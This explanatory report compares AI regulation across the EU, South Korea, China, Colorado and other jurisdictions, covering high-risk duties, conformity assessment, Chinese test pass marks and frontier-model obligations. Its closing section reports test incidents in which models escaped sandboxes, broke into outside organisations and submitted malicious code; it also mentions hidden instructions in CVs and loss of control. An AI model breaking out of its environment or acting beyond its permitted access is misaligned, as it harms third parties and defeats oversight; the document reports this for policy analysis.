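| 10: Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible; checks for bias | Test the tool on CVs in the languages and formats that the bank's applicants use |
| 11: Technical documentation | A file, ready before sale, that shows how the system meets the requirements | Record how scores change when the firm removes particular details from a CV |
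| 12: Record-keeping | Automatic logs of relevant events | Log inputs and scores, with an alert if one group's results suddenly worsen |
| 13: Instructions | Clear information on the system's abilities, limits and accuracy | State which languages and types of career the tests did not cover |
| 14: Human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Show recruiters why an applicant received a score, and let them set it aside |
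| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate performance throughout the system's life, and resistance to attack | Plan for changes to the supplier's model, and block hidden instructions in CVs |
| 17: Quality management | Written procedures and clear responsibilities | Name who approves a new version and who reports serious incidents |

To find out whether the tool treats ethnic minorities worse, the firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in place of a narrower rule, permits this use under strict conditions. The firm must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete it after correcting the bias. The article also allows deployers to use such data, so the bank could run its own check.

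When a provider develops a system without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. Punzi and colleagues frame their questions about data this way because their tool uses an outside supplier's language model unchanged. On that reading, the firm must vouch for the CVs on which it tests the tool, but not for the text on which the model was trained.

The firm is still legally responsible for the whole tool, including the parts it cannot inspect. Suppliers of general-purpose models must give the firms that build on them some information, but much less than they must give regulators. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves firms without enough of the evidence they need, particularly when the supplier keeps its model closed.

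Article 25 of the Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm will receive. The Omnibus version of the article expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and the Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. This strengthens the firm's bargaining position, but a small software company may still find it hard to get much help from one of the world's largest AI developers.

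### Self-assessment, outside assessment and the CE mark

The firm uses this evidence in the conformity assessment. For the CV tool, Article 43 requires internal control, a procedure in which the firm checks its own work. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool and will monitor it as the documentation describes. No outsider has to review this before the tool goes on sale. The same procedure applies to every use in Annex III except biometrics.

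A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people from their faces, may carry out its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt). Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this purpose, must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

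Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added. If that law requires a notified body to assess a medical device, the body also checks the device's AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

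Once the assessment is complete, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. The mark shows that the firm claims to meet the law's requirements, but on hiring software it does not mean that an authority or independent expert has agreed. The firm must also register itself and the tool in the EU database, most of which is open to the public.

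A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The term means a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Quarterly retraining does not count if the firm described it and its expected effects on performance in advance, but adding a feature that scores video interviews would.

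Customers can become providers too. A bank that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. The original firm must then hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose the tool's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the bank access for testing. A company whose product is not high-risk can avoid this duty to help by stating clearly that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

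### Fines

A provider that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the main duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

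National authorities will supervise most providers. The Commission's AI Office will supervise a provider instead if the same company, or group of companies, developed both the CV tool and the general-purpose model inside it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

### The missing standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Two of the most important are the draft standards prEN 18228, on risk management, and prEN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are responsible for both. In October 2025 they opened prEN 18286 to public comment, making it the first of the AI Act standards to reach that stage.

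A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the law only after the standard is finished and the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, so following a draft gives the provider no legal advantage. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption either.

The lack of standards affects providers differently. The CV firm can assess itself with or without them, so a standard mainly saves it work and reduces the risk of an argument with the authorities. A provider of face recognition cannot assess itself without standards or common specifications. The risk management standard may not settle the dispute over acceptable risk, because such standards usually set out a process by which each company chooses its own criteria.

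### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus also changed which products the high-risk duties cover, and eased the duties for smaller firms.

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Safety components | A component used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety |
| Machinery | AI in machinery leaves the Act's main regime; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
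| Overlap with product law | By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent product rules can replace particular AI Act duties |
| Notified bodies | Bodies approved under product laws may assess AI requirements, if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028 |
| Technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form |
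| Quality management | Independent small and medium-sized firms may meet some requirements in a simplified way; previously only the very smallest could |
| Monitoring after sale | The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027 |

The change for machinery could be large because it removes a whole class of industrial products from the Act's direct requirements. Whether it weakens protection depends on the rules the Commission writes. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

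### Was the delay justified?

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

The European Parliament and Council argued that starting on time would have raised the cost of compliance too much, because standards were late and national authorities were slow to form. This argument has some merit, since the CV firm would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data meant, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. Providers of biometric systems would have been worse off, because they would have needed outside assessors while many of the arrangements for approving assessors were unfinished.

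Critics can answer that the Act never made standards a condition of compliance. A firm can test its tool for bias, write clear instructions and let recruiters override the scores without waiting for the standards. The delay also makes job applicants wait another sixteen months for the Act's protections because the standards are late. It may not solve the problem either, because the new dates are fixed. If the standards are late again, providers will face the same uncertainty in December 2027 unless legislators postpone the duties a second time.

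A more serious criticism is that systems sold before the new dates can avoid the duties altogether. Article 111 applies the Act to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the Omnibus's preamble, a system counts as older if the first unit of its "type and model" was sold before that date. If the CV firm lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. A competitor that makes its first sale two days later must meet every requirement.

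The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The delay gave providers sixteen more months to qualify, and the preamble removed any doubt about whether the exemption covers later copies. The critics are right about products that do not change.

Software changes often, however, and a significant change to an older system's design brings in all the duties, including the conformity assessment. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but the Act defines the latter as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, and an older system has never had one. It is also unclear, for instance, whether the CV tool's design changes when its supplier replaces the language model with a newer version. A firm that finds its tool treats some applicants unfairly may also hesitate to redesign it,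 because doing so could end the exemption.

Older systems are still subject to other rules, including data protection law, equality law and the AI Act's list of banned practices. None of these requires the provider to carry out the tests and conformity assessment described here.

The exemption is temporary for the public sector. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus did not change this date. If the firm markets its tool to both city governments and banks, it will have to make the old version comply for the cities by then, but could keep selling it unaltered to banks. The rule depends on whom the provider intended the system for, so if a city buys a tool designed for private employers, whether the deadline applies may be open to dispute.

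## What do laws in Asia and the Americas require of companies?

Laws in Asia and the Americas range from requiring detailed tests before launch to imposing almost no general duty. South Korea requires risk management for AI in sensitive uses and for very large models. China requires companies to test generative AI services, which produce text, images, sound or video, before offering them to the public. Colorado passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI but replaced it before it took effect.

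### South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea modelled its AI Basic Act on the EU AI Act, but made it less strict and banned no uses outright. Its term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Park, a law professor in Seoul, has pressed for changes to the Act as a member of the country's presidential council on AI strategy.

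A system is high-impact if it operates in an area the Act lists and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, police use of biometric data, decisions on jobs and loans, and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service. The government can add areas by decree.

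The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, then narrowed the high-impact category through guidelines. Park notes that in hiring, the guidelines cover only full automation. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that in many other areas too, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really examines the output and makes the final decision. A tool that ranks a bank's job applicants for a recruiter would therefore probably not be high-impact in Korea, although it is high-risk in the EU. It could still count as high-impact if the recruiter approved every ranking without reading the CVs.

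The ministry has acknowledged that few systems currently qualify, apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver in at least some conditions. Those cars are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with their sector's safety law.

A company must classify its system before offering it. It can ask the ministry to confirm the classification, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), the ministry told companies in its draft guidelines to consider how essential the affected right is and how much the AI increases the risk, and to take into account the system's benefits and social acceptability. Two companies could easily weigh these factors differently.

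### Five duties, and whom they protect

Article 34 requires five measures for high-impact AI. The ministry's guidelines divide the work between the developer and the "AI-using business operator", which provides a product or service built on the developer's AI. The table draws on Eichen's account of that division.

| Measure | Developer | AI-using business operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Finds risks in the design, data, training and testing | Finds risks from its users, from misuse and from connecting the AI to other systems; updates the plan after complaints and incidents |
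| Explanation plan | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Explains results to users and publishes how to request an explanation |
| User protection | Tests varied risk scenarios; builds in error detection and an emergency stop | Tests the system in its real setting; handles complaints and compensation |
| Human supervision | Sets criteria for when people should intervene | Applies the criteria and keeps the ability to pause or disable the system |
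| Documentation | Keeps records for five years | Keeps records for five years |

An operator that has not materially changed the system can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it must still arrange its own supervision and keep its own records. All five measures are compulsory, but the Act only allows the minister to "recommend" the ministry's detailed version of them.

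The Act requires a plan to protect "users", but it is unclear who they are. Suppose a developer sells hiring software through a reseller to a bank, which uses it to reject an applicant. On Park's reading of the guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties, the bank is the user they must protect, and the applicant is only an "affected person". The bank has no duties. The EU would instead treat the bank as a deployer with duties towards the applicant.

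Park thinks the ministry chose this reading to spare ordinary businesses, but that a court could reject it because "AI-using business operator" more naturally describes the bank. The guidelines add to the confusion by also recommending some protection for affected people. In November 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported complaints that it was still unclear who owed which duty.

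The impact assessment is the only part of the high-impact rules that expressly protects affected people, and it has the weakest wording. Under Article 35, a company "shall endeavor" to assess a product's effects on fundamental rights before providing it. The ministry cannot order a company to do so or fine it for refusing. The main incentive is government contracts, since public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment. A company that sells hiring software only to banks therefore has little reason to do one.

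### The computing threshold

The Act also imposes safety duties on developers of very large models, whatever their use. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations used to train the system. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from):

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

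Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

Besides exceeding the threshold, the system must use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broad, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Park found in early 2026 that no Korean model reached 10²⁶ operations and that only a few American ones probably did.

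A developer that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Under the guidelines, staff independent of the development and business teams assess the risks. The developer must send the ministry documentation within three months of determining that the system qualifies. It must also report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days and report the resolution within fifteen. The high-impact rules contain nothing nearly as specific as these deadlines.

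### Small fines, and a pause before they start

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. If a company has no risk management plan, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. During this period it investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Kim Si-so (2026) reported in *Employers' Federation Seeks Longer Reprieve from AI Basic Act Sanctions* that the grace period is due to end in January 2027, but that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked for an extension because the detailed criteria are still unsettled. Smaller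 firms and start-ups also said they were unprepared.

Some critics consider the Act too weak and others too strict. When the ministry published its draft decree, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness (Lee, *S. Korea*, 2025). ITIF, a Washington think tank, wanted a narrower definition of an AI system, limited to systems that create new governance problems (*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, 2025).

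The civil society groups have the better case on hiring and lending, where a system can fall outside the rules entirely if a person makes the final decision. The industry complaint is stronger on clarity, because a company can hardly prepare for duties when lawyers disagree about who has them. The government seems to accept that the Act needs work. In November 2026, its AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI Legislation to Put Revision of Existing Laws First*.

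### China's tests for public services

China has no general AI statute, but has separate rules for particular applications. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a chatbot only for its own staff.

Article 17 of the Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion" attributes or could mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and the authorities expect providers to finish the process before launch, so the filing works much like a licence.

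A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what to test. It is based on a technical document from February 2024 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is only recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignores it may have problems with its filing. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

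The figures below come from the English translation of the standard's official text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The sample sizes are minimums.

| What the test checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample; no size given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
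| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
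| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading obscenity or false information, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical information.

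The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The bank of questions to refuse must include at least 20 on each of those 17 risks. Providers must update all question banks at least monthly. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each form of discrimination, and update it weekly.

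The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. A chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail, because it has to discuss these subjects without saying anything the standard forbids.

### What the Chinese pass marks establish

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filter removes bad answers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass, although users of the finished service may see fewer such answers.

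A model can also fail completely on one risk and still get a high overall score. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern health discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5 per cent.

Chance also affects the score. A model that answers acceptably 89 per cent of the time would still score at least 90 per cent on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. The provider may also have written the questions itself, so the same score could mean different things for two services.

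The standard largely tests what a model says. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or its tendency to evade human control. The standard also sets no pass mark for accuracy, and an assessor checks only that the provider has taken technical measures to improve it. Providers must look for hidden backdoors in the model and monitor attacks on it, but the standard sets no scores for either.

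The Chinese standard's advantage is precision. An official can repeat a test and compare the result with a published number, whereas the EU AI Act makes providers set their own metrics and thresholds. Companies also know the target in advance. However, many of the numbers measure compliance with political censorship, and a high score on those questions doesn't show that the service is safe in other respects. It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. In a note on its translation, CSET questions whether they can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

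### What Colorado first required

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which AI unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or health care.

Developers and deployers would have had to use "reasonable care", a term from negligence law, to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A bank with biased hiring software could have broken this duty if a reasonable bank would have found the bias and acted on it, but not merely because the software was biased.

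The law required the bank to have a risk management policy and programme, and to complete an impact assessment of the software. The assessment had to describe the software's purpose, data and performance measures, analyse the risks of discrimination, and explain how the bank would monitor the software. The bank had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. If the bank followed the required steps, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

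Companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, also had a defence if they had discovered and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Without such protection, a company that looks for bias may create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not looking. The defence's weakness was that a company can show it has a framework in place much more easily than it can show it has used the framework well.

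### What Colorado requires now

None of these duties ever applied. Legislators first postponed Colorado's law from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged it in a federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer, and industry criticism and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws added to the pressure (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*).

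The replacement, SB 26-189, removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the impact assessment. Without that duty, the defence for following a framework no longer serves a purpose. The new law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions on employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

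The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date. Companies may therefore have very little time to study the rules before the law applies.

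The 2024 law was clearly the stronger of the two for preventing discrimination, because the new law does not make the bank look for biased patterns before it starts using the software. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so if the software rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others, nobody can learn this from a single notice. The records may help the attorney general find the pattern later. Supporters of the change can argue that notices and records are cheaper for small employers, and that ordinary discrimination law still applies to a biased rejection.

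### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies systems as high, medium or low risk and requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before use. Systems already in operation have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law adopts much of the EU's approach, but its deadlines are earlier than the EU's postponed ones.

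Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 would ban some uses of AI and require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The Senate approved it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies was still reviewing it in spring 2026, according to Park, so companies had no duties under it yet. The Chamber can amend the text, so the final requirements may differ from the Senate's version.

### The choice not to impose a general duty

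Japan and the United Kingdom have chosen not to require companies in general to manage AI risks. Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use, and relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. In a 2023 white paper, the UK government left AI to existing regulators and promised to focus on outcomes in particular applications. It wrote: "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies."

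Park defends this approach by arguing that harms from AI vary widely and are hard to separate from the older harms in each field. A faulty diagnostic tool, for example, has little in common with an unfair lending tool. Medical and financial regulators already know what to look for, so a general law could make a hospital prove the same thing twice.

The approach works less well where no regulator examines products before sale. A British regulator can act against a discriminatory employer, but the maker of hiring software can launch it without approval, and a rejected applicant may never suspect that the software was at fault. Both countries have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, though ratifying it would not oblige them to pass a general AI law.

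### Use, computing power or a public launch

The Korean, Chinese and Colorado laws apply under different conditions, so a company can have heavy duties for a product in one place and none for the same product in another.

| Product | South Korea | China's generative AI rules | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that advises a recruiter who really decides | Probably not high-impact | Not covered if only companies use it | Covered if it materially influences the decision |
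| Hiring software that rejects applicants automatically | High-impact | Not covered if only companies use it | Covered |
| A small company's public chatbot | Notice and labelling | Assessment and filing if it can influence public opinion | Not covered unless it influences a listed decision |
| A state-of-the-art model above 10²⁶ operations | Safety duties if it could cause broad harm | Assessment and filing if offered to the public and able to influence opinion | Not covered unless it influences a listed decision |

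The argument for regulating AI by use is that harm depends mostly on what people do with a system. The same language model can suggest recipes or reject a loan application, and only the loan decision justifies an impact assessment. Regulating by use also places the duty close to someone who knows the setting. But legislators have to predict which uses will matter. The approach also encourages disputes over classification, and a lot can depend on a single dispute, as Korea's treatment of human review shows.

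Computing power is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a high threshold spares small companies. A threshold also covers dangerous uses that nobody has listed, which is its main advantage for general-purpose models. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Park points out that a model's abilities now also depend on how much computing it uses when answering, which a training threshold does not count. Korea's two extra conditions reduce the risk of regulating a large but harmless model, but they also let a developer dispute whether its model qualifies.

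Whatever one thinks of the content of China's tests, requiring them before a public launch makes sense, because a launch is the easiest event for an authority to notice and a fault in a popular chatbot can reach millions of people within days. But the requirement doesn't cover systems that companies use on people without offering them to the public, including most hiring and lending software.

Korea's law imposes duties based on how an AI system is used or how much computing power went into training it, which covers more kinds of risk than either criterion alone. It still does not cover a smaller model that ranks job applicants when a recruiter makes the final decision. China's rules do not cover that system either, and Colorado's replacement law does not require anyone to test it for bias.

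## What must developers of the most capable models do before release?

Before release in the EU, developers of the most capable AI models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and notify the European Commission. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. None of these laws requires official approval before release.

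### A model without one intended purpose

The AI Act's high-risk rules measure a system against its intended purpose. This works for a firm that sells CV-ranking software, because the firm knows who will use the tool and how a mistake could harm an applicant. The developer of the language model inside the tool cannot list every use or set a pass mark for each, because people use the same model to draft letters, write software and study chemistry. The developer may also discover some of the model's abilities only after training it.

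The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Only providers of models with systemic risk also have safety duties.

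A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the products that others build on the model. A model that could help criminals attack many hospitals at once may pose such a risk. A slight bias towards men's CVs probably does not qualify, since much weaker models show it too, so the firm that sells the CV tool remains responsible for that problem.

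### The computing threshold

Article 51, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches this level when trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission has estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros.

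The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, which can happen before training ends. It may then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Providers of open-source models in this category have the same safety duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The threshold is quickly becoming outdated. In 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and many of those models would be well behind the most advanced ones. The experts asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Their statement appears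 in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of their text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
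- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office.
- Keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The article doesn't list required tests, set a pass mark or specify when the provider must test, although the Act's preamble stresses the period before a model first goes on the market. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can rely on the code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that uses another method must satisfy the Commission that the method is adequate.

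The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. CSET found that the Code's Safety and Security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and that companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to it.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

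Under the Code, a developer must have a written framework that explains how it will assess risks, what results would require more protection, and who is responsible. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

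The developer then identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to democratic processes or public mental health, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. A scenario for cyberattacks might describe a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

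The Code also requires the developer to set criteria for acceptable risk. For each compulsory risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer in this example might define one tier as breaking into a small, undefended network without human help, and a higher tier as doing the same to a well-defended company. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around protections. The developer decides where to set each tier and must justify its choice.

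The evaluation should show what a capable and determined user could do with the model. Testers therefore need adequate computing power, the kind of tools such a user would have, and a version of the model with as few safety restrictions as possible. They must also try to defeat the protections the developer plans to rely on. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Outside evaluators who are financially independent of the developer must also test the model. The developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

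The developer uses these results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. If the model broke into the well-defended network, the developer might have to postpone the release, limit access to vetted customers or add protections, and then assess the model again.

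Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the developer's reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is about to appear.

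The report is due by the time of release, but if the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send its reasons at once and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office could therefore receive the full evidence three weeks after the public starts using the model. The public may get much less, since developers must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

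The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
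| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

### Tests that reached real systems

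In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four such incidents. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

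Two more companies confirmed similar breaches: Meta, as CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google, according to The Indian Express (2026) in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute had left internet access on, and says that no harm resulted.

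Required tests for dangerous abilities can therefore be dangerous themselves. The Code partly addresses this by treating a model that escapes or commits sabotage as an insider threat and calling for developers to run models in isolated environments. But isolation can still fail if the network is misconfigured, and in these cases the testers wrongly believed they had isolated the model.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

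The European Commission gained its enforcement powers a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

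These powers can stop a release in practice, but the Commission has to act on its own initiative, often at short notice. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts behind the Code had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit.

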